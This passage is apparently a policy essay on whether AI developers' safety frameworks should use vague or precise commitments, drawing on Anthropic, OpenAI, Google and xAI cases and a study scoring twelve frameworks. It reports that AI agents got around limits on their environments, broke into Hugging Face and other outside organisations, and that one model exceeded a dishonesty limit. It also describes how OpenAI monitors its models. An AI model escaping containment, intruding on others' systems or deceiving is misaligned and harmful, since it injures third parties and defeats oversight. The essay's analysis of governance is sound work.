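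Kaplow's reasoning partly supports the developers. Few companies build frontier models, each generation raises new questions, and a detailed rule for ASL-5 might never apply to a model anyone builds. But some decisions recur with every release, such as how to judge whether a model can help a novice with biology. For those, the same reasoning favours working out the answer once and writing it down.

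Kaplow was comparing costs under a legal system in which someone other than the driver decides whether the driver was careless. A small example shows what changes when a company judges itself. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a rule written today has a probability *p* of requiring the right thing, and the company always follows it. A standard applied later has a higher probability *q* of pointing to the right thing, because more is known by then, but the company follows it only with probability *f*. The rule leads to the right action with probability *p*, and the standard with probability *q* × *f*, so the rule wins when

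*p* > *q* × *f*.

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, the standard does better when *f* is 0.7, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is above *p*. It does worse when *f* is 0.6, because 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the two are equal when *f* is 0.625. With these values, a company that correctly expects to know much more later still does worse with the standard if it follows its own better judgement less than about 63% of the time.

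The assumption that companies always follow rules is optimistic. If the company follows the rule only 90% of the time, the rule's score falls to 0.45, and the standard scores higher even when *f* is 0.6. Anthropic missed its three-month testing interval and then lengthened it, which shows that a company can break an exact rule or change it.

The example also assumes that waiting will improve *q*. In biology, companies waited most of a year for the laboratory results, which were inconclusive and applied to models that were no longer the newest. If knowledge about dangerous capabilities keeps arriving late, *q* may never be much higher than *p*, and the case for deciding later weakens.

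Some mistakes are also worse than others. A rule that requires an unnecessary filter and a rule that allows a dangerous model to be released without one are both wrong, but the first inconveniences some biologists, while the second could help someone cause an epidemic. People who are unsure what to require can write the rule so that most of its errors are on the side of caution.

### Principles first and rules later

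Developers make the same argument about law. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests. The law would make it illegal to lie about complying with the framework but would not prescribe the thresholds or the tests. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would work badly because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It later borrowed from this approach for the non-binding goals in its Roadmap. The Frontier Model Forum has also asked for requirements to stay adaptable while the science develops.

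Hong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their trial, writing that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models". But an exact requirement can still change. A regulator could set a numerical threshold and be required to reconsider it after each new trial. Rapidly changing evidence is a reason to revise the text often, and it supports vague wording only if the evidence goes out of date faster than the text can be revised.

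In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at GovAI, recommend that governments begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as making their systems safe and secure. They say regulation should probably rely more on rules over time. They also think that the right level of detail varies by requirement, and that lawmakers could already write some requirements as rules.

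Their proposal combines broad principles with close oversight. Regulators and outside parties would monitor how developers followed the principles, and governments would urgently build up the staff and expertise to do this. In the example above, this oversight keeps *f* high. A voluntary framework that adopts the broad principles but lets the company judge itself keeps the part of the proposal that is easiest for the company.

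Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if people contest them, so the list also suggests what should trigger a move to rules. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, while regulators have limited expertise and can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The list also includes the assumptions that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty and that their incentives do not match the public interest.

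Parts of the science have already matured. Anthropic reports that it put ASL-3 into practice at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies now run similar classifiers against biological weapons. Filters for dangerous biology requests have now been tried in practice, so a legislature could require them. Protection against a model that pursues its own goals is still at an early stage, and a rule about it would be much more of a guess. A regulator that followed this reasoning would require the filters now and wait to write rules for the other protection.

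The assumption about incentives will still apply as the science matures, and it affects who should decide when a practice is ready to become a rule. If developers decide, they can keep finding reasons to wait. A legislature could avoid this by giving each principle an expiry date, after which the regulator would have to replace it with a rule or explain publicly why it still couldn't. Trial results could also trigger the change. METR's author wants developers to think in advance about which results would call for stronger safeguards, and developers could publish those results as a threshold before the next trial begins.

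### Stating how much risk is acceptable

Many critics agree that the science is immature but draw the opposite conclusion. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a mature industry assumes it has probably missed something important and leaves a margin for it. MIRI published their essay in a series that represents the authors' own views. The essay covers versions of five frameworks from before April 2025, so its criticisms of particular passages may no longer apply.

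Their examples come from industries where people also face unknown dangers. Oil companies distinguish documented risks from those nobody in the organisation had formally expected, and they investigate near misses partly to document more of the unexpected ones. Nuclear plants have enough redundancy to survive several unprecedented failures. NASA often publishes both its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. Offshore operators similarly have to argue, in a safety case, that an installation is safe.

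Collman and colleagues want AI developers to publish an estimate of the total risk they create, the reliability of their safeguards, the rates at which their tests miss dangers or raise false alarms, and how much remaining risk they are willing to accept. They acknowledge that some numbers will be guesses. Poor understanding should show up as high uncertainty, and others can then criticise the estimate.

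Anthropic's policy of March 2025 left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company could justify leaving out a danger by showing that its probability was below a stated level. Not understanding the danger doesn't show that. If anything, it makes the risk estimate less certain and calls for a larger safety margin.

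SaferAI takes a similar view and has worked out more of the procedure. A developer would first state the risk it is willing to accept, as a probability of harm of a given severity. It would then use that to derive the capability level that triggers safeguards and how well those safeguards must perform.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for example, forecasters considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial. They associated a result in which AI made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the yearly chance of such an outbreak without AI were 1 in 1,000, an illustrative figure, the doubling would add another 1 in 1,000. A developer that was responsible for all of this increase and would accept an added risk of only 1 in 5,000 would need safeguards that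 prevent 80% of the added harm.

But if the chance without AI is really 1 in 100, the doubling adds 10 in 1,000, and the safeguards have to prevent 98%. Nobody knows the starting figure well enough to say which calculation is right, so a precise tolerance could rest on a number that someone made up. This is the best objection to numerical tolerances, because NASA and the nuclear industry have records of how parts fail, while AI developers have no comparable record of engineered epidemics. Collman and colleagues admit that good risk management in new industries has usually taken decades of trial and error.

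Still, the calculation shows where people disagree, because someone who thinks that 80% is too low has to say which input is wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), by contrast, gives its summary ratings in words. The February edition rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low "but with substantial uncertainty". One reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and both could agree with the report. Anthropic already had the science it needed to give a range, and only had to be willing to let people argue with it.

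### Applying safeguards without proof

A developer can also say exactly what it will do when it is unsure. It might promise to apply the stronger safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. Even if the threshold stayed vague, the developer would know what to do when the evidence was inconclusive.

Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the biological threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out the way it had for earlier models. Its evidence at the time included a much smaller trial, which the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had its safeguards removed. The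 consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A trial that small could hardly have proved much either way.

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It turned on the safeguards that its framework sets for that level, including monitors that screen for dangerous biology.

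Both companies made their decisions long before the results of the large trial, which was still in progress when OpenAI decided. If either had waited for that trial to show a clear effect, it would have gone without the safeguards for more than half a year. The trial found no clear effect, so a policy that required safeguards only after proof would still not have required them.

The cases count against the claim that immature science prevents firm commitments, but they also show what made the commitments possible. Anthropic's policy had put the burden of proof on the company since October 2024. The company had also defined ASL-3 in detail beforehand, so it knew which safeguards to turn on once it could not rule out the threshold. It had no list of safeguards for ASL-4, and a promise to take precautions means little if nobody has decided what they are. METR's author argues that a developer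 that starts building safeguards only when a trial shows the need will be late, since the recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build.

The safeguards also cost much less than a pause would have, so these two cases don't show that companies would act as firmly at the higher levels.

It is also hard to say whether either company needed the safeguards. The large trial suggests that models of that period gave novices only modest help. Anthropic later said, according to the news site WDBO, that Opus 4 had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. But ASL-3 addresses a different threshold, the one for helping novices, so this does not show that the precaution was unnecessary. Running the safeguards had some value as practice either way, because later models were more capable.

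"Cannot rule out" is itself imprecise. One company that is 95% sure a model is below the threshold might say it has ruled out the danger, while another that is equally sure might not. The stated error rates that Collman and colleagues request would help, because a developer could commit to applying the safeguards whenever it estimates more than, say, a 5% chance that a model is above the threshold. Company staff would still have to estimate that chance, but they could no longer adjust the standard of proof after seeing the result.

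Other parts of a precautionary commitment need no judgement about biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced blocking classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted, had access to those platforms. Scientists may be years from knowing exactly how much a model helps a novice, but a company can already write down which conversations its filters must cover and check whether they do.

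## The argument that flexible wording lets safeguards be tightened quickly

Developers also defend loose wording because it lets them react quickly. If a company's policy sets only aims, such as keeping severe risks low, the company can act on a new danger the day it is discovered. A more detailed policy may not cover the danger, or may require a safeguard that no longer works, in which case the policy is no use until the company amends it.

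But no safety framework forbids a company from doing more than it promised. A developer that has promised to test its models every three months can test them every week. One that has promised to filter requests about biology can start filtering requests about cyberattacks without changing its policy.

The argument therefore also has to assume that complying with a detailed commitment uses up something the company needs to deal with the new danger, perhaps its safety staff's time, its board's approval or its managers' attention.

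### What a detailed text might cost

Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published a month before he joined Anthropic, that the research needed for a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades. He concluded that companies should publish "relatively vague" commitments, marked as preliminary, and improve them as problems appear. He compared these to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from it. He also suggested that critics look less at how rigorous the commitments are and more at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the questions they have left open.

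This is a good reason to publish a rough policy early. But it doesn't show that a company with an exact policy will react more slowly to a new danger. An exact policy that the company revises every few months would also pass Karnofsky's test.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that laws drafted in 2023 and 2024 could have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the most important dangers. He was explaining why Anthropic had supported transparency laws instead. His point applies with less force to a company's own policy, which is much easier to amend than a law. The best evidence that a company's own policy can misdirect attention is still Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic concentrated on limiting outbound data.

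Approval seems to be a smaller obstacle. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in about three years, even though its board has to approve the changes.

Suppose ten people work on safety, seven of them on duties that the policy spells out, and a new danger calls for a safeguard that takes 30 person-weeks to build. If the policy sets only aims, all ten can switch to the new safeguard and finish it in 3 weeks. If the seven have to carry on with their written duties, the other three need 10 weeks. If the board can suspend those duties but takes 2 weeks to do it, the three complete 6 person-weeks of work in that time. All ten then complete the remaining 24 in 2.4 weeks, so the safeguard is ready after 4.4 weeks.

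In the last case, the detailed text adds a delay of 1.4 weeks, since 70% of the staff were occupied during the 2 weeks of waiting (0.7 × 2). The premise is therefore strongest when written duties occupy most of the safety staff and amendments are slow. It is weak if the company can find people elsewhere. The company could finish in 3 weeks without suspending any of those duties if it moved seven equally capable engineers over from product development.

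The flexible company in this example moved quickly because it took seven people off their existing safety work for 3 weeks. This makes the company safer only if that work mattered less than the new safeguard.

### What prompted OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI repeatedly tightened its safeguards between August and November 2026, after several incidents in which its agents got around the limits on their training and test environments. In one incident, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

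A written threshold prompted the clearest of these decisions. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of its then-unreleased model Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security describes a model at that level as able to find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or to attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused all work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

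OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The company therefore had a written reason to protect Astra long before any customer could use it. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI made the final designation on 1 September. If the company had waited until then to tighten safeguards, the less secure work could have continued for another 25 days.

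The framework's general wording mattered at the next step, when OpenAI had to decide which safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring it introduced. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which review the model's tool use and any reasoning they can see. A fixed list of safeguards written in 2023 would probably not have included this kind of monitoring, and might have sent the engineers to work on something less useful.

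But the threshold explains only part of the monitoring. OpenAI monitored any reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or evaluation that involved tools and a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That cut-off was not one of the framework's levels. After the finding of 7 August, the company extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools.

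The pauses in August also had mixed causes. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones, saying it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend. Help Net Security links these steps both to the Hugging Face attack and to the finding about Astra. The April 2025 framework set thresholds only for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had listed related dangers, such as a model undermining its safeguards, for further research, so no threshold for misaligned behaviour could have triggered the hold.

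OpenAI made some decisions outside the framework's levels. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. In September, after another incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Both times, OpenAI was responding to something a model had done, not to a test result that placed the model at a particular level.

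OpenAI gave general reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, says the company holds back models when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". It does not tie the decision to a capability level. Astra's Critical rating may have made OpenAI more demanding about the successor, but the company could have used the same phrase about a model at any level.

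The November account describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it has access to. The company has therefore extended the framework's open wording to all three stages. It does not require an outside check, or even an internal one, for every decision, since it writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

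### Whether loose wording made OpenAI faster

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal reports that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. This supports the complaint that detailed text goes out of date. But OpenAI had already paused the training and tightened its research environments when it announced the rewrite, so the old text did not prevent those steps.

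Many of the new measures are also precise. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In November OpenAI wrote that frontier training should have no live internet access. IT之家 reports that a central control can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. A company that can adopt rules like these within weeks doesn't need vague wording to tighten its safeguards quickly.

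The staff time came mostly from research on new models. Help Net Security reports substantial engineering work and significant costs and delays to frontier research, and the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, said researchers could not continue their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI had to accept slower progress on its models, but it didn't have to drop other safety duties to find the time.

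Anthropic similarly reassigned staff when it delayed training its next model from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, dozens of people from technical teams had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to join them. Both companies had far more people outside safety work than in it, so the shortage in the invented example may be rare at large developers, though small ones might have fewer people to move.

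### Anthropic's delay of Mythos

Anthropic offers a better case for flexibility, because it restricted models over a danger that its policy did not cover. It first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month it adopted version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer listed cyber operations. It still held back their general release until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready, and until then let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them.

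Amodei gave this account on 21 October in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the delay was one of nine decisions that Amodei said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine criticisms by Calvin, along with the reply. Two concern the wording of Anthropic's commitments. Calvin objected that version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise to slow down or stop if there wasn't enough assurance about the risks, and that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the policy, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended both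 changes as necessary for flexibility.

The Mythos delay is evidence that a company will sometimes make a costly decision that no written policy requires, but it is poor evidence that the company needed looser wording to do so. Anthropic could have held back a model over cyber risks just as freely under the earlier version of its policy, which had fixed thresholds for biology and research. To show that the looser wording helped, Amodei would need evidence that staff would otherwise have been busy with less useful duties, or that managers would have overlooked the cyber risk because they were watching the listed ones. The second is possible, but it is hard to overlook a model that is unusually good at attacking computers.

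Anthropic may also have had other reasons for the delay. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he believes that legitimate considerations unknown to the public forced the company to make several of them. He doesn't say whether Mythos was one of those cases.

### What the critics answer

Flexible wording that lets a company tighten a safeguard quickly also lets it leave the safeguard unchanged. OpenAI's framework allowed it to monitor its agents in training more closely before July, but it did not. The company now writes that the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely only on isolating its models. A specific duty to monitor them would have made OpenAI address the issue earlier, although someone would have had to foresee the need for that duty.

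Critics can point out that much of the tightening came after harm. OpenAI restricted its research clusters after its agents had attacked another company, and stopped training for 11 days after a further incident. But developers do sometimes tighten in advance. OpenAI acted on Astra's cyber abilities before Astra had taken part in an attack, and Anthropic restricted Mythos before general release. Amodei also denied that an incident had caused the delay to Anthropic's next model. In the Astra case, though, OpenAI had a written threshold that specified what to look for, so its best example of foresight supports having more such thresholds.

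A company also needs suitable people to use flexible wording well. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A policy that asks only for sufficient safeguards depends heavily on who is left to judge them, whereas a new manager can at least read what to do in a policy that names the safeguards.

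Finally, critics object that outsiders could not have required most of these steps. The pressure on developers in September was mostly public appeals. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wrote that OpenAI should remove GPT-6 Astra from public use if it could not guarantee safety and monitor the model effectively. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models, but neither lawmaker could point to a promise that the company concerned had broken.

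The law may not help much with this, because both companies now keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It also says that OpenAI will continue to develop the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. OpenAI can therefore add a safeguard to the Preparedness Framework without necessarily making it a legal duty. This removes one reason to hesitate before tightening, but it also makes the safeguard easier to withdraw later.

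The claim that outsiders are powerless has one large exception. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #173* that the White House shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 by imposing export controls. The administration's stated reason was a jailbreak of Fable. When officials called Amodei, he tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they complained that he was not taking the problem seriously enough.

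Amodei may have been right about the jailbreak. Even so, Anthropic was free to tighten its safeguards immediately, declined to go as far as the government wanted, and then had to. The government used a power designed for other purposes rather than enforcing a commitment in Anthropic's policy, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could have known in advance what would lead to a shutdown. A published threshold would have given both sides something more definite to argue about.

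### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

A company could tighten safeguards as quickly as a loosely worded policy allows, and still limit its freedom to weaken them, by using a different procedure for each. For example, one executive might be able to add a safeguard with immediate effect, while removing it would require a published reason, a 60-day wait and the consent of an outside body. The wait would give outsiders time to object.

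Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a general rule of this kind. OpenAI's escape clause comes closest, since it sets conditions the company must meet before it relaxes a requirement. But the clause applies only when OpenAI is responding to a rival's release, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The company could also drop the clause in an ordinary revision.

Anthropic uses the same approval procedure whether a change tightens its policy or loosens it. It can also change its Roadmap goals, although Mowshowitz notes that it will try not to make them less ambitious. He concludes that the central principle of the arrangement is trust, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

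According to InfoCom, Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements for developers that states could tighten but not relax. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures first steps, "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can shorten the wait as easily as it introduced it.

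InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which developers could loosen only as evidence accumulates and confidence in safety techniques grows. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed each set level. OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not tell whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. Shared limits would reduce the pressure on a cautious company to reverse its measures, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

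A one-way rule requires someone to decide whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard, and that decision can be disputed. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, an outsider could reasonably have called it a loosening, but the company believed the change would produce better tests.

The rule could also slow the response to a new danger. In the invented example, the flexible company was fast because it dropped old duties, which a one-way rule would treat as loosening. If the seven people had to continue those duties for a 12-week notice period, the other three would finish the new safeguard after 10 weeks, before any of the seven could help. The rule would need an exception for temporary suspensions, with a fixed date for resuming the old duties.

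Companies might also hesitate to write down a safeguard that they could not easily remove. If OpenAI's monitoring produced mostly false alarms, a 60-day wait would make the company keep paying for the extra computing, so it might prefer to run the monitoring without promising it. It could instead adopt a new safeguard as a trial with a published end date, then either make it permanent or explain publicly why it had stopped. Anthropic could do this with its 14-day wait.

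## The case against vagueness: outsiders cannot check what was promised

The arguments for loose wording mostly concern a company that wants to act well and needs room to do so. But outsiders also make decisions that depend on the company's safety framework. A government has to decide whether to regulate, a bank has to prepare for models that can break into its systems, and a rival developer has to decide whether it can be cautious and still compete. Critics say vague commitments are of little use to any of them, because outsiders can't predict from the text what the company will do, tell afterwards whether it kept its word, or penalize it if it didn't.

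### Predicting, checking and imposing a cost

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model with strong hacking abilities until its filters stop 99% of harmful requests in a published test. If the latest result was 90%, a bank can guess that it has some time to prepare. If the developer promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the bank would have to know how the members of an internal committee think to make the same guess. Rival developers have the same difficulty, and this may do more harm, because a company is more likely to delay a model if it expects the others to delay theirs.

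Checking is also hard after a release. Gallagher gives an example from Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies follow their own policies. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

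When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

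Google may have kept its promise. Puzzle scores don't show whether a model can help make weapons, and Google says it did the extra evaluations. But its framework doesn't define how large an increase is "material", so outsiders can't tell whether the promise required those evaluations. If the framework had listed benchmarks and the size of increase that triggers an evaluation, outsiders could have checked this on the day of release.

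An outsider who finds an apparent breach still needs a way to penalize the company. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's published limit on dishonesty, then argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The limit was an exact number, but xAI could still dispute which models it covered, and in August 2025 nobody had the legal power to settle the question. Gallagher also quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

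### What vague text does inside the company

Vague wording also affects the staff who apply it. Staff who have spent months on a model usually want to release it. If a clause has two reasonable readings, they can choose the one that permits the release without lying or even noticing that they made a choice. Later decisions can then rely on earlier ones, until the company has settled on an interpretation that nobody would have written down at the start.

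Critics can use Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic to argue against vague text. If employees feel that much pressure under a fairly specific policy, they have even less basis for resisting it under one that says only "as appropriate".

A clear commitment also helps an employee who objects. She can tell her manager that the policy requires a test and that nobody has run it. If the policy requires only "sufficient safeguards", she can only say that she disagrees with her superiors' judgement. SB 53 protects certain employees who report problems, but a report is more persuasive if it names the requirement the company broke.

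### A study of twelve frameworks

The most detailed evidence on what companies have promised comes from SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge. The researchers adapted them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

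For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a percentage score, supporting quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk because it documents a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median score was zero.

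Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This "peer ceiling" is higher than any company's score because different companies do best on different criteria.

| Area | Best existing practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
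| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The differences between the areas help test the argument from immature science. Companies have the most room to copy one another in governance, where they can also borrow from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, though a company can appoint an auditor without understanding the science of risks such as engineered viruses. The ceiling on scores is lowest for risk analysis, where Stelling and colleagues accept that some necessary practices may still be under development.

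Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. It was often unclear who could make or veto these decisions. Many companies promised to develop safeguards without specifying them. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could lower theirs too. They concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

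These scores do not measure how safe a company is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, that the scores reflect whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that the scoring involves subjective judgement. A company could copy all the best clauses, score 54% and ignore them, while another could take excellent precautions without writing them down. Anthropic had the highest score, yet in July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped their test environments and got into three outside organisations (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Although this is only one company, and it had replaced the scored framework by then, the incident shows that a high score guarantees little.

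The study also can't settle whether exact commitments make AI safer, because it assumes that companies should specify thresholds and safeguards in advance. Its criteria come from a risk management proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. Someone who thinks early specification is harmful would have chosen different criteria. But the study weakens the claim that companies cannot write anything more specific, because some company had already written the commitments that account for most of the gap between 18% and 54%.

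### What Anthropic's employees told Habryka

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, objected to what Anthropic employees had told him before the company revised its policy. He says they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast. They meant that Anthropic, like Ulysses, had bound itself in advance so that it could not give in to temptation later.

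Habryka says the subject came up because he believed Anthropic had already broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities. Many employees disputed that the company had ever made that promise. In almost every conversation, he says, they contrasted it with the policy, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. When the company removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, he concluded that they had misled him.

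Critics had also circulated an older comment by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as evidence that the company had presented its policy as a firm promise. Hubinger replied that they had misunderstood it. He said he had been answering someone who said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change the text. He still thought the conditions were "very clear, right in the text". He added that people should now expect less from such policies, because his case for them had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he had come to think extremely unlikely.

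Habryka answered that the text left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would think a pause was a good idea when the time came. If they didn't, he said, they would change the policy. He thought Anthropic should have called the policy an internal document, published for transparency, that made no promises about the future.

Both men describe the same policy accurately. Anthropic had specified the trigger for a pause fairly clearly, at least by industry standards, but it could also revise the policy. A reader who saw the clear trigger could easily overestimate how firmly it bound the company.

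Karnofsky objects that "revise anytime" is a poor description of the process, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. If a model had crossed a threshold in the autumn of 2025, while the old policy still applied, Anthropic would have had to follow it, rush through an amendment or openly break it. So a commitment that takes a year to change can bind a company in an emergency, but it does little against a danger the company foresees more than a year ahead.

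Anthropic's defenders have conceded part of the complaint. Karnofsky wishes the first version had not given such a strong impression of a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Drake Thomas, the employee who felt something like grief for that version, has admitted the early versions were ambiguous. One critic said people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who promised what and who relied on it.

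A clear threshold contributed to this misunderstanding because readers took its precision as a sign of permanence, which complicates critics' frequent calls for clearer thresholds. A sentence explaining how Anthropic could change the policy, and what it would do if competitors did not follow, would have helped those readers more. If employees were telling outsiders that the policy was not provisional, then not everyone understood that it was, contrary to what defenders of flexibility often say. In that case, Anthropic gained trust from a promise it was not making, and it will have more trouble getting people to believe its next one.

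### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's framework?

In February 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework showed how much can depend on a missing condition. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards for the High level.

The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards required by its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that, under the disputed clause, a model with High cyber capability needs special safeguards to prevent misaligned behavior such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. If it had broken its framework, it had probably also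 broken SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the clause, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". In the system card, it had tried to clarify that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so did not require the safeguards.

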